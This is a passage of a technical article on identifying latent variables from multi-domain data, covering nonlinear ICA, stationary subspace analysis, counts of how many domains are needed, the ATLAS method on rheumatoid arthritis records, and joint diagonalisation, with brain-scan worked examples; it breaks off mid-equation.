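# Identifying latent variables from multi-domain data when only some components change

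## The model and what it means to recover a latent variable

A latent variable model explains measurements by quantities that nobody measured. For instance, a brain scanner records signals at thousands of points in the head. Neuroscientists commonly treat those signals as mixtures of a much smaller number of latent variables, called neural sources, each a brain region or a network of regions. Finding the sources from the signals alone is hard even with unlimited, noise-free data, because many different sets of sources can produce the same signals. A latent variable is identifiable when the distribution of the observations determines it, up to harmless differences such as a change of unit.

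Data from several domains can supply information that a single dataset lacks. A domain is one of several sources of the same kind of data, such as one subject in a scanning study, one hospital, or one style of picture. Often the same process turns latent variables into observations in every domain, while the distributions of some latent variables differ between domains. Signal-processing researchers were using such changes to separate linear mixtures by the mid-1990s, and work from 2016 onwards extended the idea to nonlinear mixtures (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023, *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*).

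### The model

Write x for one observation (a scan, as a list of numbers) and z = (z_1, …, z_n) for the n latent components behind it. A mixing function g turns one into the other:

x = g(z).

The function g is smooth, invertible and the same in every domain. Because g is invertible, anyone who knew it could compute z from x. In the linear case, g is a matrix A, so x = Az, and column i of A is the spatial pattern that source i produces on the scan.

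Each domain has a label u. The n_c invariant components, z_c, have the same distribution p(z_c) in every domain, while the n_s changing components, z_s, have a distribution p(z_s | u) that depends on the domain. Much of the literature calls the first group "content" and the second "style". The components are also independent of one another within each domain, except where dependence between them is the issue.

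Functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through blood flow, is a good running example. Xu, Parkkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures*, treat each subject as a domain. All subjects share the mapping from neural sources to measurements, but they differ in how strongly the sources vary. Suppose there are three sources: a visual and an auditory network that behave alike in every subject, and an attention network that fluctuates weakly in some subjects and strongly in others. Then n_c = 2 and n_s = 1. For images, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation*, give the background (sand, trees, sky) as a typical changing component.

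The analyst has samples of x and knows which domain each came from, but does not know g, the values of z, or which components change, and often has to guess n as well. The data are also unpaired, meaning that no scan of one subject corresponds to a particular scan of another. Paired data, where two observations are known to share the same invariant values (such as a photograph and an altered copy of it), make the problem easier, but they do not exist when the domains are different patient populations.

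### Two models, one distribution

Hyvärinen and colleagues call a model identifiable if any two parameter settings that give the same distribution of observations must be equal. They illustrate this with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, enough tosses reveal it. But if a computer draws a hidden Gaussian number with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reports heads whenever the number is at least zero, the chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 therefore gives the same distribution of tosses as a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20. Because the problem lies in the model, no estimation method can fix it.

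In the multi-domain model, suppose the true mixing function g and an alternative ĝ, each with its own latent distributions, give the same distribution of x in every domain. Inverting the two functions on the same scan x gives z = g⁻¹(x) and ẑ = ĝ⁻¹(x), so the map h = ĝ⁻¹ ∘ g takes the true components to the alternative ones. Identifiability theory consists largely of finding out which maps h the assumptions allow.

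The data determine neither the order of the components nor their units. Doubling a source and halving its column of A, for example, leaves every scan unchanged. With a nonlinear g, the ambiguity in units becomes larger, because g can absorb any invertible function of a single component. Component-wise identification therefore means that each estimated component is an invertible function of exactly one true component, ẑ_j = h_i(z_i), and no two estimates share the same true component.

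Block identification is a weaker requirement. A group of components is block-identified when ẑ_c = h_c(z_c) for some invertible map h_c acting on the group as a whole. In the example, each of the two estimated invariant coordinates may mix the visual and auditory networks, but together they contain all the information about both networks and none about attention.

Whether recovering a block is enough depends on its use. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, call a task identifiable when all models that fit the data equally well give the same answer to it. A block is enough for holding the invariant components fixed while studying something else, because an invertible transformation of z_c loses no information. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, note that this includes adjusting for confounders, the variables that influence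 both a treatment and its outcome. Measuring a treatment's average effect on a latent outcome requires more than a block, because the size of the effect depends on the scale used for the outcome.

### Why one domain is not enough

With a single subject, a linear mixture, and independent Gaussian components of variance 1, the density of z depends only on the length of the vector. For any rotation R, z′ = Rz therefore has the same distribution as z, and with A′ = AR⁻¹ it reproduces every scan exactly, since A′z′ = AR⁻¹Rz = Az = x. Yet if R turns the visual and auditory axes by 45 degrees, the new "sources" are (z_1 − z_2)/√2 and (z_1 + z_2)/√2, each an even blend of two networks. Counting equations also shows that the data cannot determine A. A Gaussian distribution holds no information beyond its means and covariances, and three measurements have six distinct variances and covariances, while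 A has nine unknown entries.

Non-Gaussian components make recovery possible in the linear case. Two independent components spread evenly over the same interval fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose two coordinates are no longer independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) builds on this. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) states the classical result that linear ICA recovers the components up to order and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian.

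This solution fails once g may be nonlinear. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing functions are unrestricted. Their 1999 journal paper is the usual reference. The result relies on a construction by Georges Darmois from the early 1950s. Given two measurements x_1 and x_2, suppose y_1 is the percentile of x_1 among all samples, and y_2 is the percentile of x_2 among samples with the same value of x_1. Percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 within any group, so y_2 has the same distribution for every x_1 and is therefore independent of y_1. This makes y_1 and y_2 a valid pair of "independent components", although y_1 is just x_1 on a new scale. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) rightly calls this absurd, because any observed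 variable could pass for a latent component if independence were the only requirement.

Starting from a different function of x_1 and x_2 gives a different pair, and there are infinitely many functions to start from. Knowing the distributions of the true components in advance does not help, because we can stretch y_1 and y_2 to match them. Gresele and colleagues add that the construction gives independent outputs even when the true components are dependent. Finding independent outputs is therefore not evidence of having found the true components.

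A second family of false solutions reuses the Gaussian rotation. Each true component is transformed separately until it is Gaussian, the components are rotated together, and the transformations are then undone. The distribution of z is unchanged, but each new component mixes several old ones. This is why non-Gaussianity, which helps identify linear mixtures, does not solve the problem here. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) makes this point and restricts g by limiting which latent components affect which measurements. The alternative is to leave g general and add domains.

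### What a second domain adds

Any solution must fit every domain with the same ĝ, so a second domain can rule out a false solution that fits the first. Suppose we add to the example of three Gaussian sources a second subject whose attention network has four times the variance. The cloud of sources, round in the first subject, is stretched along the attention axis in the second. A rotation that blends attention with vision is undetectable in the first subject, but it makes the recovered sources correlated in the second. This rules out that rotation, because the model requires independent components in both subjects. (For linear mixtures, this can be turned into a method by comparing covariances between domains.) A rotation that blends only vision with hearing remains possible because the cloud is still round in that plane. The data therefore identify attention as a separate component but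 can't separate vision from hearing.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove in general that the ambiguities of a multi-domain model are the transformations admissible in every domain at once. Each further domain can therefore shrink this set or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it. If the second subject had shown four times the variance in all three networks, the cloud would have grown but stayed round, and every rotation would still have been admissible. The theorems therefore all assume some form of sufficient variability, meaning that the domains must differ enough and in enough independent ways. The main practical question is how many domains that takes, and the answer depends on the form of g and on how many components change.

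### The assumption that few components change

Most results for partly changing components rest on a preference called the minimal change principle. Kong and colleagues apply it by keeping the number of changing components as small as possible. In *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026), the principle is that distribution changes across domains stay within a low-dimensional manifold, so a few parameters describe them.

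One reason to assume that only some components change is causal. If the process behind the data consists of separate mechanisms, a change of circumstances should disturb one or two of them and leave the rest alone. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis makes this assumption explicit for components that cause one another. Another reason is that fit alone can never favour the simpler model, since a model in which every component may change can fit any data that a model with one changing component fits. In an example from Kong and colleagues, each domain shows the handwritten digits 0 to 9 at its own angle of rotation. A model in which everything may change could match the 1s of one domain with the 9s of another, and so lose the meaning of the digits, which stays the same across domains.

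The theorem of Kong and colleagues for changing components also requires fewer domains. It needs 2n_s + 1 suitably different ones, where earlier results often needed 2n + 1. With n = 64 latent components, of which n_s = 4 change, that is 9 domains instead of 129.

The assumption that only some components change is economical, which is a reason to hope it is true but not evidence that it is. It looks doubtful for some brain scans, because age, illness or a different scanner could each alter many sources at once. Xu and colleagues avoid it with a linear model in which the scale of every source may change from subject to subject, provided the scalings vary enough. The analyst therefore has to justify the assumption for each dataset.

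### Scoring recovery

Researchers test a method by simulating data with known z and comparing the estimates with the true values. They use two scores, one for each kind of identification.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures component-wise recovery. It is the average absolute correlation between true and estimated components, under the one-to-one pairing that makes this average largest. If the first true component correlates at 0.20 and 0.95 with estimates A and B, and the second at 0.85 and 0.30, the best pairing matches the first with B and the second with A, and the MCC is 0.90. A rank correlation often replaces the ordinary one when the estimate may be a nonlinear function of the true component.

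For a block, the one-to-one pairing makes no sense, and researchers use the coefficient of determination, R². They train a regression to predict the true block from the estimated one and report the share of variance it explains. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) writes it as

R² = 1 − Var(z_c − Reg(ẑ_c)) / Var(z_c),

here in the notation used above, where Reg is the trained regression, linear or nonlinear. A value of 1 means that the estimated block contains the whole of the true one. If the two blocks have the same number of coordinates and the regression is smooth, it also means that nothing from the changing components has leaked in. A larger estimated block could score 1 and still carry such a leak.

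Kong and colleagues simulated two invariant and two changing components and scored the changing pair by MCC and the invariant pair by R². With three domains, MCC was 0.67 and R² was 0.59. With nine, they were 0.91 and 0.85. An even blend of two independent components, the 45-degree rotation described earlier, has an MCC of 0.71, so 0.67 is no evidence that the changing components were separated.

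In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested both scores on artificial estimates of known quality. When the true components were strongly correlated, the MCC of a thoroughly mixed estimate approached 1. With only two samples per estimated component, pure noise had an MCC of 0.83. This second problem shrinks with more samples, and they advise reporting the score of a random estimate next to the real one. R² was reliable in both tests, but with a linear regression it cannot distinguish separate components from mixed ones, so it is suitable for blocks but cannot show component-wise recovery.

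Dependence between the true components creates a different problem for R². Yao and colleagues trained a model to extract one of three causally related components. Its estimate predicted that component with an R² of 0.998. It also predicted the other two, which it was not supposed to contain, with R² values of 0.75 and 0.80, because they were related to the target. When components depend on one another, a high R² therefore shows that an estimate is informative about a component, but not that the component has been isolated.

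## Linear mixtures: separating what changes from what does not

In a linear mixture, x = Az, an analyst can separate the invariant components from the changing ones using only means and covariances. This identifies the components as two blocks, not individually. With ten components, it can take as few as two domains or as many as eleven, depending largely on whether the two blocks are uncorrelated.

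### Uncorrelated blocks

Let A_c be the n_c columns of A that belong to the invariant components and A_s the n_s columns that belong to the changing ones, so that x = A_c z_c + A_s z_s. Suppose that in every domain each invariant component is uncorrelated with each changing one. Write C for the covariance matrix of z_c, which is the same everywhere, and Λ_u for the covariance matrix of z_s in domain u. The observations in domain u then have covariance

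Σ_u = A_c C A_cᵀ + A_s Λ_u A_sᵀ.

The first term does not depend on u, so it drops out when we subtract the covariance of a reference domain, numbered 0:

Σ_u − Σ_0 = A_s (Λ_u − Λ_0) A_sᵀ.

Every column of this difference is a combination of the columns of A_s. If the changing components are also uncorrelated with one another, Λ_u − Λ_0 is a diagonal matrix of the changes in their variances. When none of these changes is zero, the difference has the same column space as A_s. One pair of domains is then enough to determine how many components change, which is the rank of the difference, and the whole space of directions along which they move the observations.

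The column space of A_s lets us separate z_c from z_s. Let the rows of W be n_c linearly independent vectors orthogonal to that space. Then WA_s = 0, so Wx = WA_c z_c, which is an invertible linear map of z_c. Let V have n_s further rows, chosen so that Vx is uncorrelated with Wx. If Vx depended on z_c, it would be correlated with Wx, so Vx depends only on z_s.

In the brain-scan example, let z_1 be vision, z_2 hearing and z_3 attention. Suppose the three measurements are

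x_1 = z_1 + z_3, x_2 = z_2 + 2z_3, x_3 = z_1 + z_2 + z_3,

so that attention has the pattern (1, 2, 1). As before, all three sources have variance 1 in subject 0, and attention has variance 4 in subject 1. Writing each matrix row by row, the covariances are

Σ_0 = [2 2 2; 2 5 3; 2 3 3] and Σ_1 = [5 8 5; 8 17 9; 5 9 6],

and the difference is

Σ_1 − Σ_0 = [3 6 3; 6 12 6; 3 6 3].

Each column is a multiple of (1, 2, 1), the attention pattern. The weights (2, −1, 0) and (0, −1, 2) are orthogonal to this pattern, so they give two mixtures of vision and hearing without attention, 2x_1 − x_2 = 2z_1 − z_2 and 2x_3 − x_2 = 2z_1 + z_2. The combination uncorrelated with both is x_1 + x_2 − x_3 = 2z_3, which is attention alone because no other component changes. Separating the components of a larger changing block requires joint diagonalisation, a search for one transformation that makes every domain's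 covariance matrix diagonal.

Comparing a domain with a reference identifies only the components that differ between them. If eight components change, each in a different domain, finding them all takes nine domains including the reference, whereas a single pair of domains in which all eight differ could be enough. *Stationary subspace analysis based on second-order statistics* (Flumian, Matilainen and colleagues, 2021) combines evidence from many domains. The method first whitens the data, so that their overall covariance is the identity matrix I, then computes the covariance S_u within each domain and averages the matrices (I − S_u)². An invariant component has variance 1 in every domain and contributes an eigenvalue of zero, while the eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues span the changing block. Squaring prevents a rise in variance in one domain from cancelling a fall in another.

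When the domains are stretches of a single time series, the analyst decides where one ends and the next begins, and that choice can hide a change completely. Flumian and colleagues cut a simulated series with a strong seasonal cycle into six equal intervals. The cycle looked the same in each, so none of their three measures, for changes in mean, variance and autocorrelation, detected it. With intervals of unequal length, the measures for mean and variance could detect it. They added the autocorrelation measure because a series can change how strongly each value depends on the previous one while keeping its mean and variance.

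### Stationary subspace analysis

It is a strong assumption that the blocks are uncorrelated in every domain. An attention network that fluctuates more may also begin to move together with the visual network. Suppose that in subject 1 attention still has variance 4 but now has a covariance of 1 with vision. The difference becomes

Σ_1 − Σ_0 = [5 8 5; 8 12 8; 5 8 5].

This matrix has rank 2, and its columns span the patterns of both vision and attention. The earlier recipe would therefore classify vision as changing and keep only x_3 − x_1 = z_2 as invariant.

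Yet the variance of vision has not changed, and neither has that of the blend 2x_1 − x_2 = 2z_1 − z_2. The blend's weights are v = (2, −1, 0), and their product with the new difference is (2, 4, 2), so the blend fails the earlier test, (Σ_1 − Σ_0)v = 0. But the change in the blend's variance, vᵀ(Σ_1 − Σ_0)v, is 4 − 4 = 0. When the blocks are correlated, the analyst has to replace the linear test with this weaker, quadratic one.

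In 2009, a machine-learning group in Berlin introduced stationary subspace analysis, which builds on that condition. It looks for a matrix P with n_c rows such that Px has the same mean and covariance in every domain. Unlike independent component analysis, it does not assume independent sources, as Blythe, von Bünau and colleagues (2011) point out in *Feature Extraction for Change-Point Detection using Stationary Subspace Analysis*.

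The method first shifts and whitens the data so that the domain means μ_u average to zero and the domain covariances Σ_u average to I. It then compares the distribution of Px in each domain with a standard Gaussian, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two distributions that is zero only when they coincide. Between Gaussians the divergence depends only on means and covariances, so the data themselves need not be Gaussian. For domain u it equals

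½ [ trace(PΣ_uPᵀ) + |Pμ_u|² − n_c − log det(PΣ_uPᵀ) ].

Because the covariances average to I, the traces add up to the same number for every P with orthonormal rows. Dropping the constants leaves the objective

minimise Σ_u ( −log det(PΣ_uPᵀ) + |Pμ_u|² ) over all P with PPᵀ = I,

where the first Σ denotes a sum over domains. For a single source whose variance is 1 in one domain and 4 in the other, whitening rescales the variances to 0.4 and 1.6, and the sum is −ln 0.4 − ln 1.6 ≈ 0.45. A source with constant variance scores 0.

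The objective is not convex, so a gradient search can stop at a local minimum. Analytic SSA, a later variant that Flumian and colleagues review, replaces the logarithm with a second-order approximation and turns the search into an eigenvalue problem. The analyst must also decide how many rows P should have. *Stationary subspace analysis of nonstationary covariance processes* (Sundararajan, Pipiras and Pourahmadi, 2019) expresses the dimension of the invariant block through the eigenvalues of certain symmetric matrices and derives statistical tests for it.

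What the method recovers is lopsided. Adding attention to vision would make the visual signal change between subjects, so no valid P can do it. Adding vision to attention leaves a signal that still changes: with uncorrelated sources, z_3 + z_1 has variance 2 in subject 0 and 5 in subject 1. In general, for any matrix M with n_s rows and n_c columns,

x = A_c z_c + A_s z_s = (A_c − A_s M) z_c + A_s (z_s + M z_c).

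The right-hand side is an equally good model, with the same invariant components but different changing ones. Means and covariances therefore determine z_c up to an invertible linear map, but allow any linear function of z_c to be added to z_s. They also determine the space spanned by the columns of A_s, but not the space spanned by the columns of A_c. An analyst can thus identify the scan patterns that the changing sources produce but cannot reconstruct the sources' activity. The ambiguity disappears if z_s and z_c are uncorrelated, because z_s + Mz_c correlates with z_c unless M is zero.

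The loss does not matter for some purposes. Blythe and colleagues wanted to detect when an industrial process changes state, so any strongly changing signal would do. If the covariance between the two blocks is constant over time, the combination that changes most is the one orthogonal to the invariant block after whitening. If that covariance varies, as it did in their fault-monitoring data, another combination changes more, and they find it by maximising the same objective instead of minimising it. In simulations, three change-detection algorithms were significantly more accurate on these signals than on the raw data.

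### Counting the domains

A perfect score does not prove that P is right. In the example with correlated attention and vision, the combination z_1 − (2/3)z_3 has variance 13/9 and zero covariance with z_2 in both subjects, so this combination and z_2 pass the test just as well as the true pair, z_1 and z_2. A third subject rules out the false pair, unless that subject's covariance between attention and vision is exactly a third of the rise in attention's variance. *Algebraic Geometric Comparison of Probability Distributions* (Király, von Bünau and colleagues, 2011) makes the same point for two measurements, where two covariance matrices can agree along some direction even if no invariant component exists.

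We can work out how many domains are enough by counting unknowns and equations. A candidate for the invariant block is an n_c-dimensional space of weight vectors inside an n-dimensional one, and it takes n_c·n_s numbers to specify it: each of n_c basis vectors can tilt in n_s directions. Each covariance difference must vanish on the whole candidate space. That is one equation for every distinct entry of a symmetric n_c × n_c matrix, or n_c(n_c + 1)/2 equations. With m differences, which come from m + 1 domains, the space of false solutions has dimension

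δ = n_c·n_s − m·n_c(n_c + 1)/2.

Counting of this kind can mislead, because equations may be redundant. Király and Larsen (2013), in *Fano Schemes of Generic Intersections and Machine Learning*, prove that it is correct here for at least two differences, provided the covariances are generic. Generic means that they have no special relations to one another apart from sharing the invariant block. The true block is then the only solution exactly when δ is negative, which is to say when

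m > 2n_s / (n_c + 1).

Their final theorem on stationary subspace analysis gives a different condition, m ≥ 2n_s / n_c, which they describe as sharp. The two conditions can't both be right, because with a single invariant component the count requires m ≥ n, while the theorem requires m ≥ 2(n − 1). For three components, the count requires three differences and the theorem requires four.

Only the direction of a weight vector matters, so in three dimensions each candidate is a point in a plane, and each covariance difference defines a conic (a curve such as an ellipse or hyperbola) through the true point. Two such conics meet in four points, so two differences leave three false candidates. A third conic through the true point generically misses the other three, so three differences are enough. Two are not enough, even if an analyst discards any points with complex coordinates. Complex solutions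 come in conjugate pairs, so an even number of the four points must be real, and since the true point is real, at least one false point is too. The same argument works in n dimensions, where n − 1 differences leave 2^(n−1) solutions and one more difference removes all but the true one.

The count is therefore right, but the denominator in the printed condition should be n_c + 1, not n_c. As long as there are at least two differences, the printed condition is safe but requires more domains than necessary. With ten components, one of them invariant, it requires 19 domains when 11 are enough.

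Without the proviso about two differences, δ can wrongly suggest a unique solution. In the example with two invariant components and one changing component, a single difference gives δ = 2 − 3 = −1, yet two pairs passed the test. This happens because the single quadratic equation splits into two linear factors, each describing a plane of solutions. Király and Larsen exclude the case of a single difference, and for generic covariances at least three domains are needed.

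Changes in the mean help further. A difference of means, μ_u − μ_0, lies in the column space of A_s, so it gives a linear equation and removes one dimension from the search. If the means shift in n_s independent directions, they settle the matter without any covariances. Király and colleagues prove that (n_s + 1)/2 + 1 domains are enough when means and covariances both vary generically. Applying Király and Larsen's count after the means have reduced the search gives m > 2n_s / (n_c + 3). This agrees with the earlier bound at n_c = 1 and is lower when more components are invariant. For ten components the requirements are:

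| Changing components | Invariant components | Domains needed, covariances only | Domains needed, means and covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| 8 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 2 |

Fewer domains are enough when fewer components change, because a false solution can tilt in fewer directions and each difference between domains imposes more equations on the larger invariant block. In the earlier example, where four of 64 components change, three domains are enough to recover the invariant block of a linear mixture. The nonlinear theorem of Kong and colleagues requires nine domains to separate the changing components in that example.

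These figures assume that each domain disturbs the changing components thoroughly. A hospital that differs from the reference in only one or two of them produces a difference of low rank, which carries less information. Király and Larsen show that the count still holds for generic differences of rank at least 2n_c, but it can fail below that rank. In the extreme case, only the variance of one changing component differs, so the difference is a constant times aaᵀ, where a is that component's column of A. The equation (aᵀv)² = 0 reduces to aᵀv = 0, which imposes n_c conditions on the candidate block instead of n_c(n_c + 1)/2. Identification then requires n_s such differences, so five changing and five invariant components require six domains instead of three.

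The guarantee for low rank is also limited. A difference that is zero on the invariant block has rank at most 2n_s, so it can reach rank 2n_c only if at least as many components change as stay fixed. When most components are invariant, the case the minimal change principle favours, the theorem covers only differences of the highest possible rank.

The count also assumes exact covariances, and estimation requires much more. Király and colleagues solve the quadratic equations algebraically instead of searching for a minimum. Their algorithm treats each difference as a list of coefficients and combines the lists linearly until one of them factors. This takes n(n + 1)/2 − n_c(n_c + 1)/2 differences, or 40 for ten components of which five are invariant, although two are enough to determine the answer. They compared the algorithm with stationary subspace analysis on simulated covariances in ten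 dimensions, using 110 domains. With little noise, the algebraic method was clearly more accurate. Its error went to zero as the noise did, while the error of stationary subspace analysis levelled off above zero. With medium or high noise, stationary subspace analysis did better. Since real covariances are always estimates, its objective is the safer default unless each domain has a lot of data.

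### When the mixing differs between domains

All of this relies on A being the same everywhere, which hospital records can violate. Two hospitals may code the same illness differently, and a change of coding system can alter how one hospital records it from one year to the next. Gu, Liao and Cai (2026), in *Unveiling Invariant and Transferable Latent Factors Across Heterogeneous Environments via ATLAS*, allow part of the mixing matrix to vary. In environment e, their word for a domain, the model is

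x = B z_c + A_e z_s + noise.

In this model, "invariant" means that the components z_c affect the measurements through a matrix B that is the same in every environment. The matrix A_e for the other components changes between environments, and the distribution of z_c may change too. Stationary subspace analysis instead requires z_c to have a fixed distribution and all components to have a fixed mixing matrix.

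Two assumptions replace the fixed matrix. First, the column spaces of [B, A_e] have only the directions of B in common across all environments. Second, z_c is uncorrelated with z_s in each environment. Gu and colleagues prove that, without noise and with regular loadings and covariances, these assumptions are necessary and sufficient for identifying the two blocks. Covariances then determine z_c up to one invertible matrix shared by all environments, and z_s up to a separate invertible matrix in each environment.

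It is easy to see why both are needed. If every A_e contained the same extra direction, nothing would distinguish that direction from a column of B. If the blocks could be correlated, then for almost any matrix S,

B z_c + A_e z_s = B (z_c + S z_s) + (A_e − BS) z_s,

and the right-hand side would be an equally good model. This is the ambiguity of stationary subspace analysis in mirror image, with the invariant components now the ones that can absorb the others.

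Two environments are enough for any number of latent components, provided their environment-specific columns share no direction beyond B. There must also be more measurements than components. If A were square, as in the brain example, the columns in each environment would span the whole measurement space, and their intersection would be uninformative. Health records suit this requirement because they have thousands of variables and few underlying factors.

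The first stage of ATLAS, the method of Gu and colleagues, finds B by comparing column spaces across environments. It estimates the column space of [B, A_e] in each environment by principal component analysis, represents each space by the matrix that projects onto it, and averages these matrices. Directions shared by all environments have eigenvalue 1 in the average, and all other directions have smaller eigenvalues. In their example, two environments each have one shared component and one environment-specific component. The shared column is b = w_1, and the environment-specific columns are 0.5w_1 + 0.9w_2 and 0.5w_1 + 0.9w_3, where w_1, w_2 and w_3 are perpendicular unit vectors. The averaged projection has eigenvalue 1 along w_1 and ½ along w_2 and w_3.

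Knowing b is not enough to recover z_c, because the coordinate of x along w_1 is z_c + 0.5z_s, plus noise. In this illustration, the two components are independent and have equal variance, so a fifth of the variance of z_c + 0.5z_s comes from z_s. AJIVE, an earlier method, uses the shared direction in this way, which is appropriate only when the columns of A_e are perpendicular to B. ATLAS estimates z_s from the remaining directions in each environment, then subtracts its contribution by regression, assuming that the blocks are uncorrelated.

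In general, the subtraction must be specific to each environment. A single set of weights that extracts z_c in every environment must be orthogonal to every environment-specific column. Gu and colleagues give a counterexample with five measurements and five environments, in which the environment-specific columns are linearly independent. These columns span the whole space, so only zero weights are orthogonal to all of them. The usual strategy of learning one representation for all environments fails here, even though z_c is recoverable in each one.

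In simulations with three environments, eight components of each kind and 1,024 measurements, the error of this first stage fell roughly in proportion to the number of samples per environment, up to about a thousand. It then levelled off near the error of an estimator given the true loadings. Neither AJIVE nor principal component analysis of the pooled data converged to the true z_c.

Gu and colleagues also tested the method on the records of 8,095 patients with rheumatoid arthritis at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. They used data from 2009 to 2018 to predict whether a patient's disease would be at least moderately active a year later, and checked the predictions on 2019, 2020 and 2021. They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen active case above an inactive one, so 0.5 is chance. Sparse regression on the raw variables averaged 0.497, pooled principal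 components 0.492 and AJIVE 0.505. The invariant components from ATLAS's first stage averaged 0.600.

The full method averaged 0.630. It also uses some of the environment-specific components, which it aligns across years using disease measures that a language model extracted from clinical notes. A version that used those measures without first separating the two blocks averaged 0.612, but it beat the full method in 2019 (0.612 against 0.601) and 2020 (0.574 against 0.554). The full method's overall lead comes entirely from 2021, when it scored 0.736 against 0.649. With only 904 expert-labelled visits for training and testing combined, this is weak evidence that separating the blocks adds much once such measures are available. The evidence for separation is stronger when no such measures exist, although even then it beat sparse regression only in 2019 and 2021 and did slightly worse in 2020.

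## Linear mixtures: recovering single components

Covariances can be used to recover individual changing components, as well as to separate the changing block from the invariant one. Two domains can be enough if the components are uncorrelated in every domain. Correlated components require more domains and the assumption that their correlations are the same in every domain.

### Joint diagonalisation

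Suppose that there are as many measurements as components, so that A is square. (With more measurements, the analyst first reduces the data to the n dimensions in which they vary.) Let Λ_u now be the covariance matrix of all n components in domain u. It is diagonal because the components are uncorrelated. Then Σ_u = AΛ_uAᵀ, and

Σ_1Σ_0⁻¹ = AΛ_1Aᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹Λ_0⁻¹A⁻¹ = A(Λ_1Λ_0⁻¹)A⁻¹.

The columns of A are eigenvectors of Σ_1Σ_0⁻¹, which the analyst can compute from the data. Each column's eigenvalue is the ratio of that component's variances in the two domains. Both facts hold even if all the components are Gaussian.

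To see this in numbers, add a fourth source to the brain-scan example, a movement network z_4, and a fourth measurement:

x_1 = z_1 + z_3 + z_4, x_2 = z_2 + 2z_3, x_3 = z_1 + z_2 + z_3, x_4 = z_3 + z_4.

All four sources have variance 1 in subject 0. In subject 1, vision and hearing still have variance 1, attention has 4 and movement has 9. This gives

Σ_1Σ_0⁻¹ = [−4 −5 5 13; 6 7 −6 −6; 3 3 −2 −3; −5 −5 5 14],

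whose eigenvalues are 1, 1, 4 and 9. The eigenvector for 9 is (1, 0, 0, 1), the pattern of movement, and the eigenvector for 4 is (1, 2, 1, 1), the pattern of attention. The left eigenvectors of the same matrix are the weights that extract the two sources: x_1 + x_2 − x_3 − x_4 = z_3 and −x_1 − x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4 = z_4.

The eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1 span a plane. This plane contains the patterns of vision, (1, 0, 1, 0), and hearing, (0, 1, 1, 0), but also their sum and difference, and the covariances do not determine which vectors in it are the true patterns. The analyst can therefore recover attention and movement individually, but vision and hearing only as a pair. If vision and hearing are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, ordinary independent component analysis within the plane can separate them.

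Components cannot be recovered individually when they share the same ratio, whether or not that ratio is 1. If movement had also quadrupled, the analyst could not have separated it from attention. A single invariant component among changing ones can be recovered because no other component has eigenvalue 1.

With more than two domains, each component has a variance profile, the list of its variances in all the domains. We can distinguish two components from covariances exactly when their profiles are not proportional. If the profiles are proportional, we can choose units that make them equal, and rotating the two components then leaves every Λ_u unchanged. If no two profiles are proportional, we can recover all the components in one step by comparing a weighted sum of the covariance matrices with the covariance matrix of domain 0, because for almost any weights the ratio of the two variances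 differs for each component.

If four components have variances (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 4), (1, 4, 1) and (1, 4, 4) across three domains, every pair of domains leaves at least two components with the same variance ratio. The variance ratios of Σ_1 + 2Σ_2 to Σ_0 are 3, 9, 6 and 12, which all differ, so the three domains together separate all four components. Xu and colleagues state that uncorrelated components require n domains, but they show only that n suitable domains are sufficient. Two domains are enough if all the variance ratios differ.

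Invariant components all have flat profiles, so no number of domains can separate them from one another by covariances alone.

Covariances estimated from samples contain errors, and in general no transformation makes more than two of them exactly diagonal. Pham and Cardoso (2001), in *Blind separation of instantaneous mixtures of nonstationary sources*, developed a joint diagonalisation procedure for this situation from the principle of maximum likelihood. Their domains are stretches of a recording in which the power of each source rises and falls. For Gaussian sources, maximum likelihood leads to the objective

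minimise Σ_u N_u [ log det diag(WΣ_uWᵀ) − log det(WΣ_uWᵀ) ] over all invertible W,

where the first Σ denotes a sum over domains, N_u is the number of samples in domain u, and diag keeps only the diagonal of a matrix. Each bracket is zero if WΣ_uWᵀ is diagonal and positive otherwise.

The brackets also show how hard it is to separate components whose profiles are nearly proportional. Suppose two components have equal variances in domain 0 but variances of 1 and 4 in domain 1. Blending them at 45 degrees then adds a penalty of ln(6.25/4) ≈ 0.45 per sample in domain 1. If the second variance is 1.1 instead of 4, the penalty is about 0.0023, and rejecting the blend with the same confidence takes roughly 200 times as many samples.

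### Components with fixed correlations

Brain networks often fluctuate together, and joint diagonalisation then gives wrong answers without any sign of trouble. Suppose two components have a correlation of 0.5 in two subjects, and the only difference is that the second component has twice the standard deviation in subject 1. Suppose also that each measurement records one component, so the true patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The covariance matrices are

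Σ_0 = [1 0.5; 0.5 1] and Σ_1 = [1 1; 1 4].

Joint diagonalisation returns the patterns (1, 0.35) and (0.18, 1), which reproduce both matrices exactly. One transformation can always diagonalise two covariance matrices at once, so a model with uncorrelated components always fits perfectly, even when the true components are correlated. *Some Uniqueness Results for PARAFAC2* (ten Berge and Kiers, 1996) points out that two domains are therefore never enough to identify components that may be correlated.

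A third domain helps only if something about the correlations stays fixed. Xu and colleagues assume that the correlations are the same in every domain and that only the scales of the components differ. Their model is

x = A D_u z,

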